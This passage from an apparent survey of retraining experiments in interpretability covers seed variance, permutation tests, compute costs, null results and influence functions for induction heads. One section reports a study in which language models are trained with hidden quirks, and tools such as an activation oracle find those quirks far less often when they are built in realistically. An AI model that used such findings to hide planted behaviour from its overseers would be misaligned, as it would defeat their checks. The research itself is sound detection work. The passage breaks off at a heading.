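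The final score of an erratic run depends on when the experimenter stops training. The split between the rules is clear only when these runs are excluded. But the data affects how many runs are erratic, so excluding them can distort a comparison between two datasets. Counting them as a third outcome is safer.

The variety of grammatical structures had a similar effect. Qin and colleagues kept the number of centre-embedded statements fixed and changed how many different structures they contained. With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the models memorised the structures and followed no general rule. With 5 to 20, training was erratic, and with at least 50, the runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. Filtering one construction out of a corpus may also reduce the corpus's variety, and so change how much the results vary between seeds.

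Removing more of a regularity does not always move the score further in the same direction. When 99% of the copied statements were right-branching, models consistently scored 0%, meaning they had learned to move the first auxiliary. When Qin and colleagues removed the remaining 1%, which were centre-embedded, the score rose to about 25%, close to random guessing. An experimenter who ran only these two conditions might have concluded that centre-embedded sentences discourage the hierarchical rule.

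### How many runs are enough

Suppose that 70% of training runs learn rule A and the rest learn rule B. The chance that four runs all learn A is

0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24

so about one study in four would find perfect agreement and miss rule B altogether. It takes nine runs to bring this chance below 5% (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). Conversely, four unanimous runs are weak evidence that a rule is universal, since a rule that only 47% of runs learn would still produce four out of four 5% of the time. Qin and colleagues' result without centre-embedded statements is much stronger. If no run out of 50 learns a rule, its true frequency is probably below 6%, because 0.94⁵⁰ is about 0.05.

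An experimenter can compare two conditions with a permutation test. If the change in the data had no effect, the labels *D* and *D′* are arbitrary, and every way of assigning them to the runs is equally likely. With three runs per condition, there are 20 ways to choose which three get the label *D*. If every score under *D* is higher than every score under *D′*, only one of the 20 ways gives this result and one gives the reverse, so the two-sided *p*-value is 2/20, or 0.10, the smallest possible with three runs per condition. With four, there are 70 ways, and the smallest possible value is 2/70, or about 0.029.

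Two of the retraining studies already described, on BERT's grammatical attention and on "a beautiful five days", used three seeds per condition, so even complete separation would not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold in this test. A *t*-test can give a much smaller p-value from three runs per condition, but it assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve, and scores that are all either 0% or 100% do not. An experimenter who wrote down the expected direction beforehand can use a one-sided test, whose smallest possible p-value is 0.05 with three runs per condition and 0.014 with four.

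With four runs per condition, a single exception makes the result non-significant at the 0.05 level. If all four runs under *D* learn rule A and one of the four under *D′* does too, the *p*-value rises from 0.029 to 0.14. With five runs per condition, one such exception gives a *p*-value of 0.048. Five is therefore a sensible minimum when the experimenter expects an almost complete reversal.

Detecting smaller effects takes many more runs. By the standard approximation, an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 70% to 30% at the 5% level requires about 24 runs per condition, while a shift from 70% to 50% requires about 93. Most studies of language models cannot do that many runs, so they should test claims that predict a large difference, such as that a circuit disappears, rather than claims that it becomes somewhat less common.

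Pairing runs by seed can reduce the noise, but the experimenter may then swap labels only within a pair. If all *n* pairs differ in the same direction, the two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.125 for four pairs and 0.031 for six. Pairing is worth this restriction only if a seed that raises the score under *D* also tends to raise it under *D′*.

Before changing anything, it makes sense to train several models on the unaltered data. If they all behave alike, a handful of runs per condition may be enough. If some learn one rule and some learn another, the experimenter will need to compare the proportion of runs that learn each rule, and can estimate roughly how many runs that will take. The experimenter should also decide at this stage how many runs to do and how to treat failed ones, because adding seeds until the difference looks convincing invalidates the *p*-value.

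### What stays the same when pretraining is repeated

Bracket strings and artificial questions are designed so that more than one rule fits the training data. Ordinary text constrains a model far more, so seeds might matter less. The main evidence comes from *PolyPythias*, in which van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more versions of each of the five smallest Pythia models. With the originals, this gives ten runs per size, from 14 to 410 million parameters, all on the same collection of documents. The seed sets both the initial weights and the way documents are combined into batches, so these runs cannot separate their effects.

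Average performance was largely stable across seeds. Within each size, runs reached similar accuracy on standard tests and went through the same phases at about the same time, and probes detected similar linguistic information in them. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers with sudden spikes in their loss, so a researcher who trained only one model of that size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier.

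Individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance and 1 for identical answers. κ peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then fell to about 0.5. If each question has four options and the models choose each option equally often, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. So two models can have the same accuracy but often get different questions right.

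*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that five of these runs assign to every possible next token. The runs first became more alike as they learned how common each token is. Between about 256 and 2,000 steps, as they began to use context, they moved apart, even though each was still getting better at predicting text. After that they slowly converged, except for the smallest models, which ended about as far apart as they had started. Runs agreed most on common words and on function words such as "the", and least on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Testing a circuit that handles rare words may therefore require more seeds than testing one that handles common words.

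Circuits also share some features across seeds and differ in others. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, repeated their analysis of heads that attend to disambiguating words ("marinated" before "lamb") on nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model. In every seed, the largest change in this attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

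Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, found the same for previous-token heads. A single curve explained 95% of the variation in their strength during training, across nine seeds of each of four model sizes. The heads' positions were much less regular, and in the smallest model they again formed in layer 3 or layer 4. The two results may partly describe the same heads, because in Rivière and Trott's sentences the disambiguating word always comes directly before the ambiguous one.

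*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracks how the role of each attention head in a small model responds to slight changes in the data. Across four seeds, the overall development was similar and the responses to repeated patterns were highly regular, but other details differed for unknown reasons.

### When two circuits count as the same

It is better to define *S* as the highest score of any head in the model than as the score of one particular head. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two heads along with their weights leaves every output unchanged. If an experimenter defined *S* as the score of the second head in layer 3, because that head was the strongest in the first model, the circuit would seem to be missing in about half of the retrained models, even with unaltered data. Taking the maximum over many heads inflates *S* somewhat by chance, but equally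 in both conditions if the architecture is the same.

The heads are in layer 3 in one model and layer 4 in the other, but this difference may not matter. Trott distinguishes five ways in which circuits in two models can correspond. They can perform the same function, form at the same point in training, occupy the same position, have the same relation to other components, or correspond to similar regions of weight space. He considers only the first strictly necessary. By that standard, the heads in layers 3 and 4 could be the same circuit. However, Trott measured only where the heads attend, which doesn't establish that they perform the same function.

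Two circuits can compute the same function without being the same circuit in any useful sense. The clock and pizza networks both add correctly, but few people would call their circuits the same for that reason. Comparing attention patterns can be too strict a test, because the same task can be done with very different patterns. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) proves that two-layer transformers can process nested brackets with many attention patterns, some of which look nothing like the textbook method of keeping a stack of open brackets. This variety may be why 32% of the deeper models that leaned towards nesting in Li and colleagues' study had no recognisable head for it.

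An intermediate definition specifies the steps of the computation and how they depend on one another. For induction, the later head must depend on an earlier previous-token head, so removing the earlier head must disrupt the later one. A model could fail this test and still predict repeated text, so passing it is informative. The definition specifies the order of the heads but not which layers they are in.

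Biderman and colleagues point out that studying a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treats the details of each seed as noise. Repeated runs on unaltered data show which details vary by seed, and a claim about what the task requires can include only the properties that persist across runs. For the smallest Pythia model, researchers can therefore claim that previous-token heads form early in training, but not that they form in layer 3.

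## What controlled training costs and where its conclusions stop

Researchers need several training runs per condition to test a claim about what training tends to produce, so they can test only the claims whose runs they can afford. The cost also limits most experiments to models much smaller than the ones people use.

### The price of a run

A common rule estimates the arithmetic in a training run from two numbers:

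operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For every token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. Fu and colleagues studied number embeddings with models of about 300 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens. One such run takes

6 × (3 × 10⁸) × 10¹⁰ = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations

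Training a model with a billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 5,200 hours on one Nvidia H200 graphics processor (GPU), according to *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026). The smaller run is 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 times as large, so it takes about 16 GPU-hours at the same rate. Small models usually use the hardware less efficiently, and the older H100 is slower, so 32 GPU-hours is a safer estimate.

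The price of an H100 depends heavily on the terms. Narahari, in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, puts on-demand rental at about $2 to $12 an hour and cites a market median near $3.39. Amazon charges $5.97 for capacity that customers pay for in advance, according to the latest update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). One-year contracts are cheaper, but SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* records a rise from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At the median of $3.39, the costs for a model of this size are roughly:

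| Design | Runs | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| one model | 1 | 32 | $110 |
| two conditions, five seeds each | 10 | 320 | $1,100 |
| ten conditions, five seeds each | 50 | 1,600 | $5,400 |
| two conditions, 93 seeds each | 186 | 5,950 | $20,000 |

The design in the last row could detect a drop from 70% to 50% in the share of runs that learn a rule. A university group could afford any of these designs, although the table leaves out failed runs and tuning. Tuning matters because a learning rate that suits one condition can put another at a disadvantage. Allen-Zhu therefore trained every configuration at its two or three best learning rates.

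Training a model ten times as large costs a hundred times as much if the amount of text grows in proportion to the model. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 40,000 GPU-hours to train on a trillion tokens, which Allen-Zhu prices at roughly $100,000. Comparing two conditions with five seeds each would mean training ten such models, for about $1 million. For runs at that price, Allen-Zhu varied only the learning rate and did not repeat seeds.

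Commercial models take far more computation to train. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok-3, which xAI released in 2025. These are about 1 million and 26 million times as many as the 300-million-parameter run used. Even Allen-Zhu's largest runs used about one ten-thousandth as many operations as Grok-3. At the H200 rate and the one-year contract price, a single repeat of Grok-3's training run would cost about $900 million.

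Patching a finished model takes far less compute than training one. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used 70 prompts to find the circuit for choosing between two names. Their method estimates the importance of every connection with a fixed number of passes through the model. If it makes ten passes, forwards and backwards, over each 20-token prompt, it processes 14,000 tokens, each needing about as much compute as a token in training. Training the same model on 10 billion tokens takes about 700,000 times as much compute.

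Slower methods also use little compute compared with training. Patching 10,000 connections one at a time over the same prompts takes 14 million tokens, each needing about a third of the compute of a training token because there is no backward pass. Training still uses about 2,000 times as much compute. Patching becomes demanding mainly when researchers repeat it many times. Tigges and colleagues, for example, searched for circuits at many checkpoints and left out the two largest Pythia models to save compute.

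### The largest controlled studies

Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, each with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, using more than a million GPU-hours in total. Models of the same size started from the same seed and saw the same text in the same order. The experiment compared architectures, the *A* in *T*(*D*, *L*, *A*, *s*).

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) changed *D* to study what makes a model memorise particular passages. They trained eight models, covering every combination of 1 or 8 billion parameters, 100 or 500 billion tokens, and ordinary text with or without insertions. The insertions were biographies, test questions and passages from books. They chose at random which items to insert and whether each would appear 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Items left out served as controls.

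The models memorised an item better when it made up a larger share of the training text. The same number of copies had less effect in 500 billion tokens than in 100 billion. In six more models, Wei and colleagues inserted the items at different stages of training and found that models can forget text that appears only early in training.

This design gets many comparisons out of one run, because each inserted item is a small randomised experiment. It works for memorisation because what a model remembers of one biography depends little on whether it also saw another. But a circuit such as an induction head serves the whole model, so an experimenter can't provide it for some training sentences and withhold it from others. A circuit study therefore needs a separate run for each observation.

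*Deep Ignorance* (2025) also changes the data before pretraining, filtering the text to give openly released models safeguards that resist later tampering.

Many small runs can use less compute than one large one. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) made more than 110 runs to study when models learn to predict individual tokens. The models had 290 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on up to 300 billion tokens. Together, the runs took 1,178 GPU-days (about 28,000 GPU-hours) on the older A100, fewer GPU-hours than Allen-Zhu needed for one model with 8 billion parameters.

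Allen-Zhu, Wei and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues mainly measured test scores, memorisation and loss. A circuit study could reuse their models if the experiments varied the training factor of interest. Wei and colleagues released all their models, data and code, and gave the models separate input and output embeddings partly to suit interpretability tools.

An experimenter who lacks the original data can't run this kind of experiment, whatever the budget. Training on *D′* requires *D*, the code that turns it into batches, and the exact optimiser settings. Pythia, OLMo and Hubble provide these, but commercial developers usually don't. Outsiders can train an open model on an altered public corpus and use the result to judge whether a similar circuit in a commercial model has the same origin, but that judgement depends on an analogy between the two models.

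### Small models and large ones

The analogy would be safer if models of different sizes learned the same circuits. Tigges and colleagues examined this by tracing circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using checkpoints from training on 300 billion tokens. The four tasks were choosing a name, choosing a pronoun, completing a range of years, and making a verb agree with its subject.

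Heads of the same kind appeared at similar points in training regardless of model size. Most models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens and name-mover heads after 2 to 8 billion. Individual heads did not always keep the same function. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began acting as a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. The model's performance remained stable because other heads began performing the same function.

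Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. They worked out the steps of the name-choice circuit at the end of training and measured how much each step mattered at earlier checkpoints. For example, to measure how much the name-mover heads rely on the subject-inhibition heads, they divided the effect of ablating the subject-inhibition heads by the effect of ablating every head that feeds into the name-movers. These shares were generally above 50% in all models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none changed dramatically when individual heads switched roles.

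This is good evidence that a description of a circuit's steps can carry over from a small model to one almost twenty times as large. The details carried over less well: circuit size increased with model size, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task, and the 160-million-parameter model did not use a kind of head that the larger models used.

This evidence is limited in two ways. The tasks were easy enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues think harder tasks could allow more varied algorithms. All the models came from one family, with the same training text and nearly the same design. Xu's ablations of Pythia and OLMo suggest that models from different families can rely on different heads for the same name-choice task.

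The study also did not change the training data, so it cannot show whether small and large models would respond the same way to such a change. A large model might learn a regularity from subtle examples that a small one misses. If so, deleting the obvious examples would remove the circuit from the small model but not the large one. The best check is to repeat the comparison at two or three model sizes and see whether the effect shrinks. Training compute grows with the square of model size, so the smaller models add little to the total.

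A run of 10 billion tokens is long enough to see induction heads and name-movers form in Pythia, but too short to see the name-mover head lose its role at 30 billion. Explaining a circuit in a fully trained model may therefore require a longer run than explaining how it first appears. Aoyama and colleagues found that the onset of induction heads depends on the number of tokens per training step, so these token counts may not apply exactly to other setups.

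### One change, several statistics

The argument for retraining assumes that *D* and *D′* differ in one feature and in as little else as possible. Natural text makes this difficult, and sometimes impossible. Suppose an experimenter wants to remove repeated words but keep every word as common as before. If "the" makes up 5% of a text and words occur independently, the chance that a passage of 100 words contains it at least twice is

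1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ − 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.96

At its normal frequency, "the" must repeat in nearly every passage of that length, so no edit can remove the repetition without making the word much rarer.

One reply is to manipulate a narrower property of the training data, such as reliability in Aoyama and colleagues' sense. An experimenter can lower reliability by changing which tokens follow a repeated token, without changing how often tokens recur.

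Another reply is to use several overlapping edits. Fu and colleagues drew numbers at random, which removed several regularities at once, so this edit alone could not show which of them mattered. They also swapped numbers between documents, which broke the link with the words but kept the order of neighbouring numbers. κ for *n* mod 10 was 28.8% after the swap and about 0% after the random draw, so that order must contribute something.

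The difference of 28.8 points measures how much that order contributes when the link with the words is gone, not how much it contributes in ordinary text. If the two sources overlap, each will seem more important when the other is missing.

A very small edit avoids most side effects. Wei and colleagues' insertions came to 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and the models' general abilities did not decline. They also trained three more models, each with only one kind of insertion, to check that the kinds did not interfere with one another. But an edit of this size can only test rare features. Repetition, for example, occurs in almost every document, so removing it means changing almost all of them.

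### What a null result can mean

If the experimenter removes a feature from the training text and the circuit still forms, the feature may be irrelevant, or a second source may be sufficient by itself. Fu and colleagues found that either ordinary text or addition problems with long numbers can produce embeddings from which a probe can read the last digit. The circle of months survived the removal of direct co-occurrences for a similar reason.

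With two possible sources, X and Y, either of which is enough, the four possible experiments come out as follows:

| Training text contains | Does the circuit form? |
|---|---|
| X and Y | yes |
| X only | yes |
| Y only | yes |
| neither | no |

An experimenter who starts from ordinary text and removes one source at a time sees only the first three rows, and may conclude that neither source matters. Removing both, as in the last row, shows that they do. Testing every combination gets expensive as the number of candidates grows. Five candidates give 32 combinations. With five seeds each, that would take 160 runs and cost about $17,000 for the 300-million-parameter model. It is cheaper to remove all five and put them back one at a time, which takes only six conditions. This shows which sources are sufficient alone, but misses any that work only in combination.

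A null result can also come from an experiment too insensitive to detect a real effect. Biderman and colleagues recount that Pythia's developers expected models to be more likely to memorise text from late in training. In their first experiments, the order of the training data made no difference, but later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction.

To guard against this, the experimenter can add a positive control, a condition in which the circuit is almost certain to disappear, and check that *S* falls. Fu and colleagues' random draw can serve as this control. By that test, their probe's score can be used as *S*, but the height of the Fourier spikes cannot.

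### Measuring circuits in the retrained models

After training the new models, the experimenter still has to find the circuit in them with probes, ablation or patching. Any errors in these methods become part of the result:

measured effect = true effect + (error under *D* − error under *D′*)

Comparing the two conditions cancels out any error the method makes equally in both, but not errors that arise because the change in training made the circuit easier or harder to detect.

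Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *The Model Organism Lottery* that this can happen. In this field, a model organism is a language model that researchers have deliberately trained to behave in some unwanted or odd way, so that they can test whether interpretability tools uncover the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues suspected that the usual training methods make the test too easy.

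Szablewski and colleagues built 61 models with about a billion parameters each. Each model had one of three harmless quirks: it believed false facts about baking cakes, favoured Italian dishes when discussing food, or brought up submarines when discussing military topics. The usual way to add a quirk is to train a finished model further on conversations or documents that contain it. They compared this with a more realistic method, which works the quirk into the model's original preference training, where the model learns from pairs of answers which one people prefer.

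The training was adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, most of them within 6 percentage points of the realistic version. Any remaining difference in how easily a tool could find the quirk would come mainly from how the model had acquired it.

One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. Szablewski and colleagues gave the oracle states from conversations unrelated to the quirk, and a second language model tried to name the quirk from the oracle's answers. On average, the second model succeeded 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models and 10.8% for the realistic versions. They also made 96 distilled models, which learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers. The success rate was 16.3% for those that learned from a trained model.

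Other differences in training had effects that were harder to predict. Szablewski and colleagues expected a quirk to be harder to find if they mixed its training examples with an equal number of unrelated ones. In eight comparisons with the oracle, mixing made the quirk clearly harder to find in two and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four. Writing new training examples for the submarine quirk also changed how visible it was, although the models mentioned submarines just as often.

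An experimenter unaware of these effects could easily misread a comparison. Suppose a circuit is equally strong in two training conditions, but a tool finds it in 41% of the models in one and 11% in the other. The change in training would seem to have removed the circuit from many models, when it had only made the circuit harder to detect.

The study concerns retraining only indirectly, because Szablewski and colleagues modified existing models instead of training them from scratch, and their tools had to name a hidden behaviour rather than trace a circuit. The order of the training examples seemed to matter little, but they checked this only for the cake quirk, which the tools rarely detected in any version.

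The results are most worrying for artificially planted circuits, because if narrow training makes a behaviour unusually visible, a method that reliably finds planted circuits may still miss natural ones. Editing a corpus and training on all of it is closer to Szablewski and colleagues' realistic version, but an odd edit could also leave unnatural traces in the model.

An experimenter can partly correct for this by measuring each circuit in more than one way. If the prefix-matching score is lower under *D′*, ablating the remaining heads should also do less damage, and the model should be worse at continuing repeated text. If all three measures fall, the same error is unlikely to explain them all. If the score falls but the model still continues repeated text equally well, it may have learned another mechanism, or the same one in a form that the score does not detect.

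### A claim about the setup or about one model

Retraining shows what a training setup tends to produce. Biderman and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an account of the training process applies to any model it produces. But people who ask about circuits often want to know about a single model, such as one a company is about to release.

Even in a perfect experiment, a feature of the training text can make a rule more common without being the reason a particular model learned it. Suppose that 70 of 100 seeds produce a model that learns rule A when the feature is present, and 30 of the same 100 do when it is absent. The feature makes rule A more common, but these totals don't show whether a particular model that learned the rule with the feature would have learned it anyway.

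Of the 70 seeds that learn the rule with the feature, at most 30 would also have learned it without the feature, since only 30 seeds do. At least 40 of the 70, or 57%, therefore learn the rule because of the feature. The share could be as high as 100%, if the 30 seeds that learn the rule without the feature are the same 30 that fail to learn it with the feature. The averages are consistent with any share in between, and running more seeds would not narrow the range.

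To answer the question for one model, the experimenter has to repeat its training run without the feature, using the same initial weights and data order. This is possible only if the developer has kept both. Wei and colleagues came close to this design by placing each insertion between two documents of an existing training sequence and leaving the rest of the sequence nearly unchanged. As with pairing by seed, the comparison is no longer meaningful when an edit changes most of the text.

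Biderman and colleagues describe the same confusion in research on data attribution, where they say researchers often conflate two questions. Some methods estimate what would happen if researchers reshuffled the data and trained again. Others estimate how much each example affected the model produced by the actual run. The answers differ because examples that come later in training have more influence. An example that happened to come near the end may have strongly affected the actual model but have only a modest effect on average across reshuffled runs.

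Retraining can still provide evidence about a released model. If a circuit forms in 20 out of 20 runs, it is probably also in the next model trained with the same setup, but confirming this requires looking inside that model.

### The case for small synthetic experiments

In *Physics of Language Models*, an earlier part of the same series, Allen-Zhu (2025) argues for training very small models on artificial tasks that each isolate one ability. Allen-Zhu contends that noise often dominates the results when academics train models on real text, typically with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Most of the limits above, by contrast, seem to favour experiments that resemble real language models as closely as possible.

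The main example is a component called a Canon layer. It adds information from the three preceding tokens to the model's internal state at each position, using a weighted sum:

*h′*ₜ = *w*₀*h*ₜ + *w*₁*h*ₜ₋₁ + *w*₂*h*ₜ₋₂ + *w*₃*h*ₜ₋₃

Here *h*ₜ is the state at position *t*, and the model learns separate weights for each entry of the state. This resembles the blended keys that Olsson and colleagues used to make induction heads easier to form, but it applies to more of the network.

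In artificial tasks, models with fewer than 100 million parameters clearly benefited from Canon layers. On real text at the usual academic scale, the benefit was generally smaller than the variation between seeds. Allen-Zhu (2026) repeated the comparison with at least ten times as much text. In each of four settings, the worst run with Canon layers then had a higher average score on 13 standard tests than the best run without them. Results on the artificial tasks had correctly predicted this outcome, unlike the academic-scale runs on real text. Allen-Zhu concludes that similar scores often mean only that an experiment is not sensitive enough to distinguish two designs. The large runs also used better text, so the amount of training alone may not explain their greater sensitivity.

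Even in the large runs, models don't learn some skills. In one test, the prompt gives the birth years of three people and matches each of three others to one of them born in the same year. The model must then give the birth year of one of these others. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters scored about 50%, and all the other models scored within 5 percentage points of guessing. Hardly any of the models had learned the skill, so comparing designs on it would be pointless. In an artificial task, the experimenter can include as many examples of the skill as the models need. One such run costs a hundredth to a thousandth as much as a large run, so the budget for the 64 models could pay for tens of thousands of them.

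This is a strong argument for using artificial tasks to compare how readily different designs learn a skill, but it gives weaker support to claims about why a circuit exists in a language model. The successful predictions were about which designs score higher, and Allen-Zhu did not test whether the small and large models contained the same circuits. The artificial tasks also supply examples that ordinary text may lack. A small model that learns to answer two-step questions from thousands of examples must contain some mechanism for doing so, but the test on birth years suggests that most models trained on a trillion tokens of web text lack a reliable one.

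## Estimating the effect of a data change without full retraining

A corpus contains far more regularities than anyone could test by removing each one and retraining, so it helps to estimate beforehand which changes are likely to affect a circuit. Influence functions and susceptibilities are two ways to do this with existing models. Both calculate how a measured property would respond to a very small change in the training data, and researchers then extrapolate to a larger change. So far, they have retrained only small models to check these estimates.

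### How an influence function works

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Suppose the model's weights θ minimise its average loss over *N* examples, and one example *z* now receives an extra weight ε. The new weights minimise

(1/*N*) × the sum of *L*(*z*ᵢ, θ) over all examples + ε × *L*(*z*, θ)

For any property *f* of the model, such as its loss on a test question, the rate at which *f* changes as ε grows from zero is

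influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) is the direction in which the loss on *z* rises fastest, so training on *z* pushes the weights the opposite way. The Hessian *H* describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction, and its inverse determines how far the weights move in response. The gradient ∇*f* converts that movement into a change in *f*.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight, θ, that has to approximate the numbers 1, 2 and 6, with a loss of ½(θ − *z*)² for each number *z*. The best θ is their mean, 3, and the curvature *H* is 1. For the number 6, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3, so its influence on θ is 3. Deleting it removes its one-third share of the average, so ε is −1/3 and the formula predicts that θ will fall by 1, to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the fall,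 because deleting one of three examples is a large change to extrapolate to. With 1,000 examples, it would underestimate the effect of deleting one by only 0.1%.

Neural networks add two difficulties. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, about 2 × 10¹⁴ for a model with 14 million weights, so researchers have to approximate it. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but a language model that is forming its first circuits is far from one. Influence scores for such a model are therefore rough estimates and need to be checked.

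### Influence on a single attention head

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapted the formula to single components and checked it by retraining. (They are not the groups that studied parallel phrases and BERT.) They replaced *f* with a measure of what one component does, and allowed only that component's own weights, θ_sub, to move:

influence of *z* on the component = −∇*f*(θ_sub) · *H*⁻¹(θ_sub) · ∇*L*(*z*, θ_sub)

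For an induction head, *f* is computed on repeated random tokens, as the prefix-matching score is. Whenever the current token has occurred before, *f* measures how much the head's output raises the score of the token that followed the earlier occurrence. A simpler *f* that measured only where the head attends identified less effective training samples.

The formula leaves out indirect effects. A sample could help an induction head by strengthening the previous-token head it depends on, and the score would not include this effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and scored previous-token heads separately.

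They tested the method on Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. For the smallest model, they scored all 1,024,000 training samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999, when its induction head forms. They then retrained the model with the 100,000 highest-scoring samples either excluded from the weight updates or duplicated. They kept everything else the same as in the original Pythia run, including the data order and random seed. They ran similar experiments on the other models.

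Excluding the high-scoring samples delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with randomly chosen samples had almost no effect. The results were similar for previous-token heads. Chen and colleagues describe the changes as affecting at most 10% of samples, but this is a percentage of the samples in the training period they studied, which for the smallest model was 1,000 of Pythia's 143,000 steps. For the largest model, the duplicated samples made up 12% of the samples in the period studied.

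The highest-scoring samples were XML files, LaTeX, program code, database entries and apparent garbage such as "AczgAczgAczg". Repetition is their obvious common feature, so Chen and colleagues built a control set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, similar sources and similar entropy. Adding this set sped up the heads' formation less than adding the high-scoring samples did. The scores therefore reflect more than the number of repeats, as one would expect from Aoyama and colleagues' finding that reliability matters more than frequency.

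A language model described the structure of the 2,000 top samples from the smallest Pythia and wrote programs to generate similar text. Adding this text also raised the head's score at the end of the period, from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest model and from 0.508 to 0.558 in the largest. Text based on patterns from the largest model itself raised that model's score only to 0.521. If this holds up across seeds, researchers could look for candidate regularities in a very small model and test them in a bigger one.

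In the 160-million-parameter model, the interventions weakened some heads and strengthened others. One head's score fell by 0.26, and an experimenter tracking only that head would have misjudged the effect on the circuit.

### When the circuit forms anyway

Deleting or duplicating the high-scoring samples mainly changed how soon the heads formed, and Chen and colleagues found that the heads ended up with similar scores either way. The heads also kept developing when they ignored a random 95% of the samples in the period. High-scoring samples were spread evenly through training, and those from earlier or later steps could replace those from the steps when the head emerged.

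These samples affected when the circuit formed, but it would have formed without them. Chen and colleagues call the samples necessary and sufficient, but that is true, at most, of how fast the circuit formed. They explain the head as a collective product of the training text and say it forms once the model has seen enough of that text.

Chen and colleagues report that the top 10% of samples account for up to half of the total influence. For a rough estimate using the upper figure of half, suppose that each sample contributes a little to forming the head, which forms once the contributions reach a fixed total. Deleting the top 10% halves the contribution per step, so the head still forms but takes twice as long. Duplicating them raises the contribution per step to 1.5 times its original size and cuts the time by a third. Deleting a random 10% makes the head take only 11% longer to form.

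The convergence is compatible with the claim that induction heads exist because earlier text predicts later text. The deletions left just over 90% of the samples, and ordinary prose also repeats names and phrases, so earlier text still predicted later text. Ignoring 95% of samples at random leaves the mix of text unchanged, so it does not remove this regularity either. Testing the claim requires weakening the regularity in the whole corpus, and when Aoyama and colleagues did that, induction heads failed to form.

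Stopping a run too early can also make a delayed circuit look like a missing one. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a minimal task and found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context would then make the head take about four times as long to emerge. Chen and colleagues retrained only through the early period, so their results don't show whether the edits would have made a difference by the end of training.

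### What the edits imply about in-context learning

In-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads in these experiments. Chen and colleagues measured it much as Olsson and colleagues had, by comparing a model's loss late in a text with its loss near the start. They call the result direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning.

The edits caused both changes, but the change in the heads may not have caused the change in in-context learning. Highly repetitive text could teach a model other ways to use distant context at the same time. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) describes one candidate, function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. These heads are distinct from induction heads but correlated with them, so an edit that strengthens one kind may strengthen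 the other. Chen and colleagues concede that hidden confounders are possible.

One check would be to ablate the induction heads in models trained on the original and edited text. Suppose the loss on late tokens is 0.40 lower than on early ones in the original models and 0.30 lower in models trained without the high-scoring samples. If ablation reduces both gaps to 0.20, the heads account for the 0.10 difference between the models. If it reduces them to 0.25 and 0.15, the difference remains, so something else must account for it.

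Loss on late tokens is also too narrow a measure for the claim about in-context learning, because a model can lower it by copying names and phrases. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) separates tasks whose answer appears in the prompt from abstractive ones, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". Copying from the prompt cannot solve abstractive tasks, and the loss on late tokens is little evidence of whether a model can solve them. Olsson and colleagues had found a few induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that also helped with translation and abstract pattern matching, but their paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, called this evidence "only suggestive" about in-context learning in general. The retraining experiments add good evidence for the part of the claim that concerns copying, but little for the rest.

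### Scores for larger models

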